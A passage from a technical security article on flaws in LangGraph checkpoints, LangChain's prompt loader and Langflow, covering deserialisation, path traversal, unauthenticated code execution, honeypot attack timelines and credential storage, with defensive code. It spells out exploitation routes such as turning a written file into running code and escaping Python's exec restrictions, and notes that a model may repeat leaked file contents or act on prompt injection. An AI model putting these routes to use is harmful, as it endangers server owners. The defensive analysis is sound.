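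Judging by the fix, a JSON record could specify an object's class and list alternatives to the class's ordinary constructor, such as a function that creates the object without validating its values. LangGraph now builds the object only by passing the record's values to the ordinary constructor.

Restricting classes is not enough if the data can also choose the method, because a class that is safe to create in the usual way may still have a harmful method. An allowlist can work as intended once the loader allows only one way to build each class. The old format was probably overlooked because LangGraph no longer wrote records that needed the feature.

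LangChain's *jsonplus* also includes a MessagePack extension type for method calls, so a developer should check what a class's constructor and methods do before adding the class to the MessagePack list.

LangGraph's JSON loader also passes some dictionaries to LangChain's loader. Checkpoint release 4.1.0 made LangGraph specify which objects LangChain's loader may build, according to NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph checkpoint==4.1.0*. A team that reviews only its own calls to `load()` would have missed this call inside LangGraph.

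### A support agent in strict mode

Suppose the refund agent stores messages, the date of the request and an order. The shop defines the order and the state in a file called `shop/models.py`:

```python
@dataclass
class Order:
    order_id: int
    total_pence: int

class RefundState(TypedDict):
    messages: Annotated[list, add_messages]
    requested_on: date
    order: Order
```

When the agent pauses for approval, it also saves an `ApprovalRequest`, a small custom object that describes what the staff member is being asked to approve. The agent passes this object to LangGraph's `interrupt()` function, so it isn't part of `RefundState`.

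| Stored value | Does the list need an entry? |
| --- | --- |
| Messages | LangGraph adds the common message classes when it derives the list |
| Date | No, dates are always permitted |
| `Order` | LangGraph adds it, because the state declares it and it is a dataclass |
| `ApprovalRequest` | Yes, because the state does not declare it |

The last row resembles UiPath's experience. Its developers' objects for pausing an agent ended up in checkpoints, and users saw a warning about unregistered types whenever they resumed. The shop can register its classes when it creates the checkpointer:

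```python
serde = JsonPlusSerializer(
    allowed_msgpack_modules=[Order, ApprovalRequest]
)
checkpointer = SqliteSaver(connection, serde=serde)
```

The shop should still set the environment variable, because LangGraph derives the rest of the list only when that variable is on. The advisory puts the message classes in that derived part and does not name them among the types that are always safe, so messages might fail to load if the shop sets only the list.

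If the shop leaves `ApprovalRequest` out, LangGraph does not necessarily report an error. The UiPath developer found that blocked objects came back as dictionaries. Code that expects an object may then fail several steps later, or may skip a check:

```python
if isinstance(order, Order) and order.total_pence > 10_000:
    ask_manager(order)
```

If LangGraph has returned `order` as a dictionary, the condition is false and the agent never asks the manager. A test of strict mode should therefore check the type of every restored value, not just whether the conversation resumes.

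The list also requires an exact match on the module and class name. If a developer moves `Order` to `shop/orders.py`, old checkpoints still refer to `shop.models`, so the shop has to keep the class importable from there until those checkpoints are gone.

In *JsonPlusSerializer does not serialize exceptions*, the forum user aecote92 described a team that had saved Python error objects in its checkpoints and could no longer restore them. A reply attributed this to the JSON restriction of 2025. Saving the error's name and message as text would avoid the problem, but the original object would be lost.

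### Moving old checkpoints

The shop first needs to know what its database contains. A simple query counts the checkpoints in each format:

```sql
SELECT type, COUNT(*) FROM checkpoints GROUP BY type;
```

Any JSON rows need separate tests. After the 4.1.1 fix, some checkpoints from before October 2025 load as a raw dictionary instead of an object built with Pydantic, a data-validation library. This happens when the class has since changed in a way that the loader used to handle by skipping validation.

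To find the custom classes, the shop can load every conversation from a copy of the database under the permissive default and collect the warnings. LangChain's `register_serde_event_listener` function also lets a program record the allowlist events directly. Loading an old row this way can run any code an attacker has planted in it, so the shop should do it on an isolated machine with no keys and no network access.

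Someone has to review the results, because each warning includes the exact entry that would silence it, and a developer in a hurry might paste every suggestion into the list. If one of the rows is malicious, that would permit a function the attacker chose.

The shop could then stop storing `Order` altogether. It would change the state to hold a dictionary and rebuild the order where the agent needs it:

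```python
def order_from_state(saved):
    return Order(
        order_id=int(saved["order_id"]),
        total_pence=int(saved["total_pence"]),
    )
```

If the shop removes `Order` from both the state and the list, strict mode should return the old objects as dictionaries too. The same function could then read them, and the shop might not have to rewrite any rows. It should confirm this on the copy, because the report that blocked objects become dictionaries comes from one developer working with a particular set of classes.

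If some rows need rewriting, the shop should let pending refunds finish first, because a careless edit with `update_state` might skip the approval step. The shop would have to delete the original checkpoints separately.

A team that already deletes checkpoints after 30 days could wait for most of the old objects to be deleted. The exception is a graph that uses `DeltaChannel`, a beta feature that saves only the changes at each step. A recent checkpoint in such a graph may depend on older rows, and LangChain warns against deleting any that a remaining checkpoint still needs. If LangGraph fails to find an earlier checkpoint, it can restore an empty conversation without reporting an error.

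## Prompt configurations and uploads that name files

A strict deserialiser will still accept a file path, because the path is just text. LangChain then opens the file at that path, so whoever writes a prompt configuration like the shop's, which named `refund_policy.txt` and `polite_replies.json`, chooses which of the server's files LangChain reads, even without an account on the server.

### How a path leaves its folder

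In a file path, `..` stands for the parent folder. Suppose the shop keeps its prompts in `/srv/shop/prompts` and appends whatever name the configuration supplies to that path. The name `refund_policy.txt` leads to a file inside that folder, but `../../hello.txt` goes up two levels to `/srv/hello.txt`. Reaching a file outside the intended folder this way is called path traversal.

The attacker may learn a secret if the program reads the file, but nothing on the server changes. If the program writes the file, the attacker may be able to change the program itself and so run code.

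A leaked secret can also lead to code execution. The log-download feature in Windmill, an open-source platform for developers, let anyone read files from the server. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Windmill Flaw to Read Arbitrary Server Files Without Authentication* (2026), an attacker could use it to read an administrator's secret from the server's environment variables and then run code. Windmill does not set that secret by default, and in a standalone installation without it, the flaw only exposed files.

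### The fields in LangChain's prompt loader

CVE-2026-34070 is the path traversal that Tokarev reported to LangChain in December 2025. It affected the functions `load_prompt()` and `load_prompt_from_config()`. The maintainers' advisory, which Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* reproduces, lists the fields that could hold a path:

| Field | What the file supplies | File types accepted |
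| --- | --- | --- |
| `template_path` | The main text of the prompt | `.txt` |
| `prefix_path`, `suffix_path` | Text before or after the examples | `.txt` |
| `examples`, if it holds a file name instead of a list | Sample questions and answers | `.json`, `.yaml`, `.yml` |
| `example_prompt_path` | The layout of each example | `.json`, `.yaml`, `.yml` |

Tokarev found that the loader checked only the file type before opening these files. It did not work out where the path led, look for `..` or restrict access to one folder. It also accepted absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and so need no `..`.

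That check did exclude some sensitive files. Private SSH keys usually have no file extension, and neither does AWS's standard credentials file, although Tokarev includes AWS credentials among the data at risk. But developers often store secrets in the formats the loader accepted. Docker keeps image registry logins in a JSON file, Kubernetes settings are usually YAML, and some cloud platforms give a program its key as a text file.

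The limit on file types seems to have made no difference to the severity score, although the advisory says the score reflects it. MITRE's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026) gives the flaw the highest possible rating for loss of confidentiality and a total score of 7.5, the same as the Windmill flaw, which had no such limit.

Tokarev describes the two functions as documented public features, while LangChain says they are undocumented and outdated. Any program with langchain-core installed can call them, but it is at risk only if an outsider can influence the configuration it passes to them. A developer can start by searching the application's code for both function names, though other installed packages may call them too.

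### A platform where users share prompts

Tokarev illustrates the risk with a company that lets users create and share prompt templates. The company stores the templates' configurations in a database and loads them with `load_prompt_from_config()`. An attacker shares a template that formats customer-support replies, but its `examples` field names the server's Docker login file. When someone loads the template, LangChain reads that file and treats its contents as sample replies.

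The attack has several preconditions:

- The platform accepts path fields from its users and passes them unchanged to a vulnerable version of the loader.
- The file exists where the attacker guessed, has an accepted type, and is readable by the server's account.
- The contents get back to the attacker.

Tokarev assumes that the last condition is met. A platform that showed a preview of the finished prompt would meet it, and a model might also repeat the examples when asked. Without either, LangChain would still read the file, but the attacker might never see it. The online shop would not be at risk, because its own developer writes every prompt. CISA noted a proof of concept on 31 March 2026 but recorded no exploitation.

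### Fixed versions for both release lines

LangChain fixed the path traversal flaw in langchain-core 1.2.22 in March 2026. Teams on the older 0.3 line need 0.3.86, according to Snyk's *langchain-core@0.3.84*. Version 0.3.85 fixed the deserialisation flaw disclosed in May but not the path traversal.

Some scanners will raise false alarms about the older 0.3 line. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2193* (2026) lists 1.2.22 as the only fixed version and 0.3.86 as vulnerable, but CodSpeed's *fix(core): backport path-traversal fix to v0.3* shows that LangChain merged the fix into the 0.3 line.

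The fixed loader rejects absolute paths and `..` unless the developer passes `allow_dangerous_paths=True`. LangChain plans to remove both functions in version 2.0.0.

Several Red Hat products inherited the flaw because they contained the affected package. MITRE's record lists Red Hat's updates for Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and OpenShift AI 3.3, but it does not show whether the products loaded prompts from strangers.

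### Langflow's upload flaw

CVE-2026-5027 in Langflow let attackers write files outside the upload folder. An upload request includes a file name, which an attacker can set to anything. Tenable, the security company that published the flaw, found that Langflow's upload address, `POST /api/v2/files`, used this name without cleaning it, so a name beginning with `../` could put the file in another folder.

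Langflow checked file names only when they appeared in a URL, but an upload's name arrives in the body of the request. Corgea's *Langflow has an Arbitrary File Write (RCE) via v2 API* reproduces an advisory about this gap, which a researcher found while reviewing the patch for an earlier flaw. The storage code joined the folder and the name without checking the result, so the URL check was the only protection.

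That advisory is numbered CVE-2026-33309, which very probably refers to the same flaw as CVE-2026-5027. *Langflow &lt;= 1.8.4*, an entry in the Pentest-Tools scanner's database, links CVE-2026-5027 to the same advisory. The last vulnerable version is 1.8.4 according to the scanner entry but 1.8.1 according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-33309*. Tenable's advice to install 1.9.0 or later is safe in either case.

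### How a written file becomes code

An uploaded file does nothing until some program runs or obeys it. An attacker who can choose its location has several ways to make that happen:

- **Scheduled tasks.** Linux servers can run commands listed in certain folders at set times, so a text file written there may run within minutes.
- **Program files.** If an attacker overwrites one of the application's Python files, Python runs the new code the next time a program imports it, often after a restart.
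- **Login keys.** The attacker can add a key of their own to the list of SSH keys that the server accepts, then log in and run commands.

In each case, the account that runs Langflow needs write access to that location. The scheduled route also needs a running scheduler, which many containers lack.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, saw attackers use CVE-2026-5027 against decoys, which were real Langflow servers set up to be attacked. One ran the old version 1.6.9 and logged visitors in automatically, as Langflow does by default. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026), in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, describe what happened to it:

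| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | VulnCheck started the decoy |
| 20 May | The attacker gained a command line on the server |
| 20–29 May | The attacker installed remote-access software and other tools |
| 29 May | The attacker added a scheduled task that ran every hour |
| 30 May | A program searched for credentials for about 20 seconds and sent them to an outside server |
| 8 June | Investigators found the server connected to the attacker's control channel |

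The attacker created the scheduled task nine days after the break-in, so its purpose was to maintain access. Reiter and colleagues do not identify the file that first gave the attacker a command line.

Early news reports described milder attacks. The Stack quoted a VulnCheck executive who said on 9 June that attackers had written "what appear to be test files". The later account shows that at least one attacker had gone much further almost three weeks earlier. VulnCheck also recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts against its decoys, but the total covers three Langflow flaws and may include many attempts by the same attacker. The decoy results show that attackers will take over a vulnerable server, but they do not measure how many organisations' servers have been taken over.

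VulnCheck added CVE-2026-5027 to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June. CISA's better-known list still did not include it in August, so a team that prioritised updates using only CISA's list could have delayed fixing this flaw.

### The figure of 7,000 servers

Many reports about this flaw mention roughly 7,000 Langflow servers. VPNCentral's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* traces the number to a post linked to VulnCheck, which included a search of data from Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search counted publicly reachable Langflow servers, and VPNCentral notes that not all of them are necessarily vulnerable. According to Hexnode, the news site BleepingComputer added that the count includes historical scan results, so some of the servers may already have been offline.

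SecurityWeek correctly reported the figure as the number of servers "accessible from the internet". VentureBeat's headline was *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack*, although the article itself described the servers as exposed. At least one website then reported that attackers were exploiting all 7,000.

By August, VulnCheck could see hundreds of Langflow servers that were still vulnerable. This is a better estimate of how many remained at risk, but nobody appears to have published a count of servers compromised through CVE-2026-5027.

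### Resolving a path before checking it

The obvious defence is to refuse any name that contains `..`. This would have blocked the simplest attack on Langflow's uploads, but it examines the text of the path and ignores where the path leads. A safer function works out the destination first:

```python
from pathlib import Path

PROMPTS = Path("/srv/shop/prompts").resolve()

def prompt_file(name):
    path = (PROMPTS / name).resolve()
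    if not path.is_relative_to(PROMPTS):
        raise ValueError("This file is outside the prompt folder")
    return path
```

The `resolve()` method removes each `..` and follows any symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file or folder somewhere else. Then `is_relative_to()` checks that the destination is inside the permitted folder. The two approaches give different answers for several names:

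| Supplied name | Where it leads | Searching for `..` | Resolving, then checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `refund_policy.txt` | `/srv/shop/prompts/refund_policy.txt` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `old/../refund_policy.txt` | `/srv/shop/prompts/refund_policy.txt` | Refuses | Accepts |
| `../../hello.txt` | `/srv/hello.txt` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/srv/hello.txt` | `/srv/hello.txt` | Accepts | Refuses |
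| `latest.txt`, a link to `/srv/hello.txt` | `/srv/hello.txt` | Accepts | Refuses |

The fourth name escapes the prompt folder because Python discards the folder's path when the name joined to it is an absolute path. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to arbitrary local file read due to path traversal* describes a flaw of this kind, which let an attacker with an account read files even when the administrator had turned on Langflow's restriction on local files. OSV records another flaw, in which a user could upload an archive containing a link and Langflow would read the file the link pointed to.

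LangChain also had to do more than reject `..` and absolute paths. In June 2026, OSV's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026) reported that some LangChain loaders for prompt and agent configurations did not keep the resolved path inside a trusted folder or reject links that led out of it. Similarly, a file-search tool for agents checked a search's starting folder but not the search pattern or the matching files.

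The same advisory describes a check that compared paths as plain text. Such a check makes `/srv/shop/prompts-old` appear to be inside `/srv/shop/prompts` because it begins with the same characters. Python's `is_relative_to()` avoids this mistake by comparing whole folder names. The fixes are in langchain 1.3.9 and langchain-anthropic 1.4.6, so updating langchain-core alone is not enough.

Lazer and colleagues found that even a correct check can be out of date by the time the program opens the file. An outsider who can write to the prompt folder might replace an ordinary file with a link just after the check, so only the shop's developers should have write access.

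### Taking the choice of path away from outsiders

A program often has no need to let an outsider choose a path. For uploads, the server can generate the file name itself:

```python
from uuid import uuid4

stored_as = UPLOADS / f"{uuid4()}.upload"
```

The program can keep the user's filename in its database and show it on the page, as long as it never uses that name as a path. If Langflow had done this, the filename in an upload request could not have changed where Langflow saved the file.

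The advisory that Corgea reproduces proposes a smaller change, removing any folder names from the supplied file name, and also recommends checking the destination in the storage code. That check is worth having even with generated names, because every upload passes through the storage code, whereas a check in the web layer can miss a route, as Langflow's did.

The account that runs the server should also be able to write only to the upload folder and perhaps a few others, not to the application's own files, Python's library folder, the list of SSH keys or the folders for scheduled tasks. With those limits, an attacker could still have written files through the upload flaw but would have had trouble getting them to run. The limits don't protect against a flaw that lets an attacker read files, because the server has to be able to read its own configuration.

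For shared prompts, the platform can store the text and examples themselves instead of the names of files:

```json
{
  "template": "Reply politely to: {question}",
  "examples": [
    {"question": "Where is my order?", "answer": "Let me check."}
  ]
}
```

The platform should accept only the fields it expects and require `examples` to be a list. It has to apply the same rules to nested data, because a LangChain prompt with examples can contain a second prompt configuration with its own path fields.

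LangChain tells developers to replace the old functions with `dumps()` and `load()`, which do not open files. But LangGrinch exploited `load()`, so a platform that uses `load()` for strangers' prompts would need a patched version and a short list of permitted objects. Reading two or three expected fields with Python's ordinary JSON reader is simpler and avoids both problems.

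## Flows that contain code, and servers open by default

A Langflow flow contains Python code that the server has to run. Langflow therefore can't reduce a stranger's flow to two or three text fields, as a platform can with a prompt, which is data.

### Configurations and programs

A configuration sets values for an existing program, such as the model name or reply language, and the program's developer decides what each value can affect. A program contains instructions, which can do anything the programming language and the machine allow. Langflow deliberately blurs this distinction, which unsafe deserialisers blur by accident when they let stored data choose a function.

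Part of a flow, much simplified, might look like this:

```json
{
  "component": "Greeting",
  "settings": {"language": "English"},
  "code": "def greet(name):\n    return 'Hello, ' + name"
}
```

The JSON file contains both configuration, in the `settings` line, and a program, in the `code` line. Someone who receives the file from a colleague may think of it as a diagram with some options filled in.

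An IBM security bulletin describes custom Python components as a supported feature of Langflow, whose vulnerability reports IBM handles. The security question is therefore who may submit code. Anyone who can edit a component's code can do whatever the operating-system account that runs the server can do, so a team should give out editing accounts as carefully as server logins. Importing a stranger's flow carries much the same risk as installing a stranger's package.

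### The validator that ran code

Langflow's `/api/v1/validate/code` endpoint checks whether a component's code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could send code there without logging in, and the check ran parts of it. Sunkavally (2025) described in *Unsafe at Any Speed* how an outsider could use this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to take over the server.

Checking code can run it because Python evaluates some parts of a function as soon as it reads the definition. Default values are one example:

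```python
def greet(name=print("This runs before anyone calls greet")):
    return "Hello"
```

Python prints the message when it reads these lines, although nothing has called `greet`.

The flaw arose because the address required no login and the validator executed the code it was supposed to inspect. Version 1.3.0 fixed only the first problem, by requiring an account, so the validator still ran code for anyone who had logged in. GCVE's *Langflow &lt; 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025) classes the flaw as missing authentication, which matches the fix.

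### Automatic login

When the setting `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` is on, Langflow signs in every visitor as a superuser (administrator) without asking for a password. The setting is documented in the source code as being for development only, but it was still on by default in version 1.12.8. This is convenient for one person on a laptop, but a team that moved Langflow to a shared server without changing the setting would have made everyone who could reach the server an administrator.

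In July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) described the consequence as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-9103. Anyone who could reach the server could obtain an administrator's token, a piece of text that stands in for a password, and use it for 365 days. A second IBM bulletin from the same day described CVE-2026-9198, in which an attacker obtained a token and used it to submit code to the old validator for checking. The login that Langflow had added about 15 months earlier therefore did not keep attackers out of a server with the default settings. Version 1.10.1 fixes both flaws.

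CVE-2026-0768 seems to concern the same validator. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on 1 September. The Pentest-Tools scanner entry *Langflow &lt;=1.2.x* attributes the flaw to the validator and lists versions up to 1.2.x, all of which CVE-2025-3248 already covers. If that range is right, the two CVEs probably describe the same flaw, and attackers were still exploiting it about 17 months after the fix.

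### Public flows that accepted a caller's code

Langflow also lets users share a flow by link, for instance so that people without accounts can use a chatbot. Corgea's *Langflow: Unauthenticated RCE in Shareable Playgrounds* explains that a separate web address builds these public flows by turning their saved descriptions into running components.

Ordinarily, the visitor supplies a message and Langflow loads the flow from its database. But the address also accepted an optional field called `data`, which could hold a complete flow definition. If a request included it, Langflow built that flow instead of the stored one and ran its Python code without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what code can reach). This flaw is CVE-2026-33017. According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), some of the code ran during building, before the flow started.

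An attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which a shared link could reveal. On a server with automatic login, the attacker could instead become an administrator and create a public flow.

The 2025 remedy of requiring a login would not have worked here because it would have broken public flows altogether, as the researcher who reported the flaw explained on HackerNoon. The cause was unsafe execution of flows written by anonymous visitors, who were only supposed to run existing ones. The developers therefore removed the caller's ability to substitute a flow, according to Xakep.ru's *Агент ноль-ноль-дырка. Разбираем CVE в популярном ИИ-инструменте Langflow* (2026).

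GitLab lists 1.9.0 as the first fixed version. It came out on 14 April, four weeks after the flaw became public. OSV's March record gave 1.8.1 as the last affected version, which made 1.8.2 look safe, but Penligent reports that the security company JFrog tested 1.8.2 on 26 March and could still exploit it.

Even without the `data` field, a stored public flow can contain an agent that writes and runs code. Langflow tried to keep such agents out of public flows with a denylist, which blocks the listed components and permits all others. Lutra Security's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) reports that the list omitted several of them, including one for analysing CSV files. This flaw, CVE-2026-13448, affected versions up to 1.10.1. An allowlist would have been safer because it would have kept new components out of public flows until someone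 approved them.

A similar problem appeared in August in another public part of Langflow, the feature that lets agents on different systems call one another. Security NEXT, a Japanese news site, reports the flaw as CVE-2026-19286. If a team had turned the feature on and published an agent that required no login, an outsider could run code through it.

### The flaws IBM disclosed in October 2026

On 28 October, IBM published four more Langflow flaws, two of which scored 9.8 and required no account to exploit. According to IBM's short descriptions in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CVE-2026-93680 lets an outsider bypass security restrictions because of improper authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an outsider run code.

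IBM also says that one of the four is an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control, but does not give its CVE number. It is most likely CVE-2026-93680, because the descriptions of the other three concern code execution or poorly protected credentials. Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing attacks, has a module for CVE-2026-93680 that connects to Langflow without credentials and lists the available tools without running any code. The module's author tested it with automatic login on, and IBM does not say whether turning that setting off protects a server.

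The module connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications call outside tools. Langflow can use MCP to offer its flows as tools. IBM says one flaw allows code execution when a caller requests the list of tools, which fits CVE-2026-110186. Another IBM bulletin describes an earlier flaw, in which Langflow's default MCP setting made anonymous callers superusers in some configurations. IBM calls this an incomplete fix of a previous problem.

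| Flaw | Missing authentication? | Unsafe execution? | What the earlier fix left open | First fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | Yes | Yes, in the validator | No earlier fix known | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Yes | Yes, in the validator | Probably the same flaw as CVE-2025-3248 | Probably 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | No, the address was public by design | Yes | The 2025 fix covered only the validator | 1.9.0 |
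| CVE-2026-9198 | Yes, through automatic login | Yes, in the validator | Anyone could obtain the required login | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Yes | No, according to IBM's description | Probably part of an automatic-login control | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Yes, in effect: no account needed | Yes | IBM does not say | 1.13.0 |

Langflow has many routes to the code that runs Python, and most of these fixes closed one route at a time. Settings meant to restrict custom code also covered some routes and missed others. One setting is supposed to let only administrators submit components. IBM found that the page for custom components enforced this rule, but the address for building flows accepted the same code from any account. IBM also describes a way around the setting that forbids custom components, which worked because one filter blocked a field only if its name was exactly `code`. As with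 Langflow's uploads, the check belongs at the last step, immediately before the code runs.

### Attacks within 20 hours

GitHub published the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 the next day, 19 hours and 59 minutes later. Within another five hours, an attacker was copying the server's environment variables.

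Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks, saw them on honeypots, decoy servers like those VulnCheck ran. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost any request it receives is suspicious, and its owner can record everything an intruder does. Sysdig put vulnerable copies of Langflow on several cloud providers within hours of the advisory. It could not have seen an attack before its decoys were running, so the first attack may have come less than 20 hours after the advisory.

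The attackers' speed is less remarkable than Sysdig suggests, because the advisory, as OSV republished it, contains a complete working example. The record's timestamp shows no change after 20:16 on the day of publication. Sysdig stresses that no public proof of concept existed and that attackers worked from the advisory's description. There may well have been no separate attack program on GitHub, but the example left attackers far less to work out than a description alone would have.

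Sysdig counted six source addresses in the first 48 hours. Four sent identical code, and Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they may also have shared an operator, in which case there may have been only two attackers.

Sysdig also cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project, which show the median time from disclosure to exploitation falling from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of that fall may come from the method, because flaws disclosed in 2024 have had less time to be exploited than those from 2018, so the figures are missing more of the flaws that attackers take years to exploit. The recent median will probably rise as those cases are added, though the Langflow timeline shows that exploitation can begin within a day of disclosure.

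### Six flaws in the US catalogue

CISA's list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, sets deadlines for US federal agencies. By 30 October 2026 it included six Langflow flaws. Four of them are:

| Flaw | Added to the catalogue |
| --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 |

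CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to its catalogue a week after Sysdig first saw it exploited, and CVE-2026-55255 nearly two weeks after. It gave agencies until 8 April to fix the first, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), but Langflow 1.9.0 did not come out until 14 April. An agency that installed 1.8.2 to meet the deadline could have wrongly believed it was safe.

CVE-2026-0768 and the upload flaw CVE-2026-5027 were both missing from the catalogue despite reported attacks. Neither flaw from October had an entry by the end of that month, and the German site KIberblick knew of no attacks using them by 3 November.

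### Addresses, attempts and victims

CrowdSec collects reports of suspicious requests from a network of servers. Its *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that between 19 and 31 August, 275 addresses sent requests that matched CrowdSec's rule for a Langflow flaw that exposes files.

CrowdSec could have missed three weeks of requests, because the rule had been active only since 3 August and a public scanning template for the flaw had existed since 13 July. Its count may also include researchers' scans, which can look identical to attackers' scans. A matching request doesn't show that the target was vulnerable, or even that it ran Langflow.

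These figures can't be added to the 15,000 successful attempts that VulnCheck recorded on its decoys, because CrowdSec counted addresses, not attempts, and one attacker can use many addresses. Both companies mainly see attackers who try many servers. Someone who breaks into one chosen company, or attacks a Langflow server from inside an office network, may never touch a decoy.

Internet scans estimate how many Langflow servers are exposed. A scanner contacts a large range of addresses and identifies Langflow from the replies. It misses servers on private networks and may count decoys as real installations. It also can't detect whether someone has already broken in, even if it can read the version number. None of these methods gives the number of organisations that attackers compromised in 2026, and no reliable estimate appears to exist.

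### Authentication on by default

Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, turns automatic login off by default. As of 2 November, it was the only version with fixes for the October flaws. Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, lacks them, so a team that installs only the newest 1.12 release remains vulnerable.

Requiring a real login would have stopped CVE-2025-3248 and, on most servers, CVE-2026-9198. It would have partly protected against CVE-2026-33017, because an attacker could no longer have created a public flow but could still have used one the team had already shared.

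Strangers can also get past a login page in other ways. IBM reports that before version 1.10.1 anyone could create accounts on a Langflow server, and that one documented setting made those accounts active immediately. The flaw CrowdSec tracked, fixed in version 1.7.1, could expose the key that signs Langflow's login tokens, and an attacker with that key could forge a token. A team whose server was exposed should therefore replace the signing key as well as upgrade. Replacing the key may also cancel any year-long tokens that automatic login issued.

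The new default may not help a team whose deployment file explicitly turns automatic login on. A team that has relied on automatic login must prepare the existing account for password sign-in before upgrading. Langflow warns users who can't sign in after upgrading not to delete and reinstall the program, because they could lose their flows.

### No public exposure

Keeping Langflow off the public internet protects it from outside attackers even when its own login check is faulty. A team can put it on a private network or behind a separate server that requires a login before forwarding any request. Either would have blocked every attack in the first table from the open internet, and would also protect against unreported flaws. More flaws are likely, since IBM published records for 29 others on 29 October, the day after it disclosed the four flaws.

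Teams that need a public chatbot can give the public a small web application that accepts a message as plain text and passes it to one chosen flow. Visitors then cannot reach the validator, the login address or the address that builds flows. The message can still contain a prompt injection, so the chosen flow should not include an agent that runs code.

A private network doesn't stop an employee or an intruder who is already inside it. IBM's bulletin on automatic login says Langflow's settings could also have let any website a user visited steal an administrator's token through the browser. This might have affected even a copy running only on a developer's laptop, although some browsers restrict websites' requests to local servers.

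### Isolated execution

If outsiders do get code onto the server, isolation can limit what the code reaches. Langflow tried a form of this inside Python. Its Python Interpreter component was meant to offer only approved modules, by default just `math`. IBM found that the restriction did not work, because Python adds its built-in functions unless the developer explicitly removes them. This harmless example shows the effect:

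```python
import math

exec("print(len('hello'))", {"math": math})
```

It prints 5, although the list contains neither `print` nor `len`. The built-in functions also include `__import__`, which imports other modules, so the code could start other programs. Removing the built-ins would be a weak barrier, since Python code can often reach other functions through the objects it already has.

A dependable boundary has to come from outside Python, such as a separate container or virtual machine for each flow, with few permissions and limited network access. Attackers could still have exploited CVE-2026-33017, but their code would have reached one flow's files and keys instead of the whole server's. This isolation requires more infrastructure and makes flows slower to start.

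Isolation also fails when Langflow itself runs the wrong flow. CVE-2026-55255, fixed in version 1.9.2, let anyone with an account run another user's flow by supplying its identifier. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) cites Sysdig's explanation that code in one customer's isolated worker can't by itself reach another's, but this flaw made Langflow start the victim's flow with the victim's credentials. The service has to check who owns a flow before it starts the worker.

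### No anonymous flow-building

Until version 1.9.0 was available, Sysdig advised teams to block the address that builds public flows or to turn off public flow-building. Either step would have stopped CVE-2026-33017 without affecting teams that shared no flows, but it would also have disabled the shared chatbots that depended on public flow-building.

Anonymous callers should only be able to choose a stored flow and send it text. The fix in 1.9.0 brought Langflow closer to that rule, but the flaws of July and August showed that a public flow could still include a component that runs code on a visitor's behalf. Teams that publish flows should review every component, and do so again whenever someone edits the flow. They should read the saved file before building an unfamiliar flow, because building it can run its code.

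## Credentials inside the agent process

Many of the attackers who broke into Langflow servers first looked for credentials, such as the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of a caller's identity.

### Where the credentials are

| Place | How a credential gets there | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables | The team sets them when it starts the server | Any code in the process, and usually any program it starts |
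| A `.env` file | Developers keep settings in this text file, which the program loads at start-up | Anyone who can read the server's files or a backup of them |
| The framework's database | Users save keys for their agents or flows | Anyone with the database and, if it is encrypted, the encryption key |
| Process memory | The program needs the readable key to make a call | Code in the same process |
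| Logs | An error message or debugging line includes a password | Staff, and any outside service that receives the logs |
| The model's context | A prompt, file or tool result contains a key | The model's provider, and anyone who can get the model to repeat it |

The same key is often stored in several of these places. According to Langflow's *Global variables*, if a server has an environment variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, Langflow by default also saves the value in its database for each user. If a key enters a LangGraph agent's messages, every later checkpoint that contains those messages also contains the key.

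Langflow encrypts the values it saves this way, but by default it stores the encryption key in a file on the same server. Encryption therefore protects the credentials if someone steals only the database, but code running as Langflow can read both the database and the key. EnterpriseDB, a database company that offers Langflow to its customers, warns that its flow builder encrypts all users' values with a single key, so one compromise exposes every user's values.

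The encryption was also weak in some installations. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access*, if the administrator chose a secret shorter than 32 characters, Langflow used a random-number generator unsuitable for cryptography to turn it into an encryption key. An attacker could reproduce the key and decrypt the stored credentials. Version 1.11.0 fixes this flaw, CVE-2026-8470.

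### Stored, usable and disclosed

A credential is stored wherever a copy of it exists. It is usable by a process that can make calls with it, and disclosed once an outsider has learned its value. An attacker can do a lot of harm with a key that nobody has disclosed. Suppose the shop's program has already set up a connection to its model provider:

```python
answer = model.invoke("Say hello")
```

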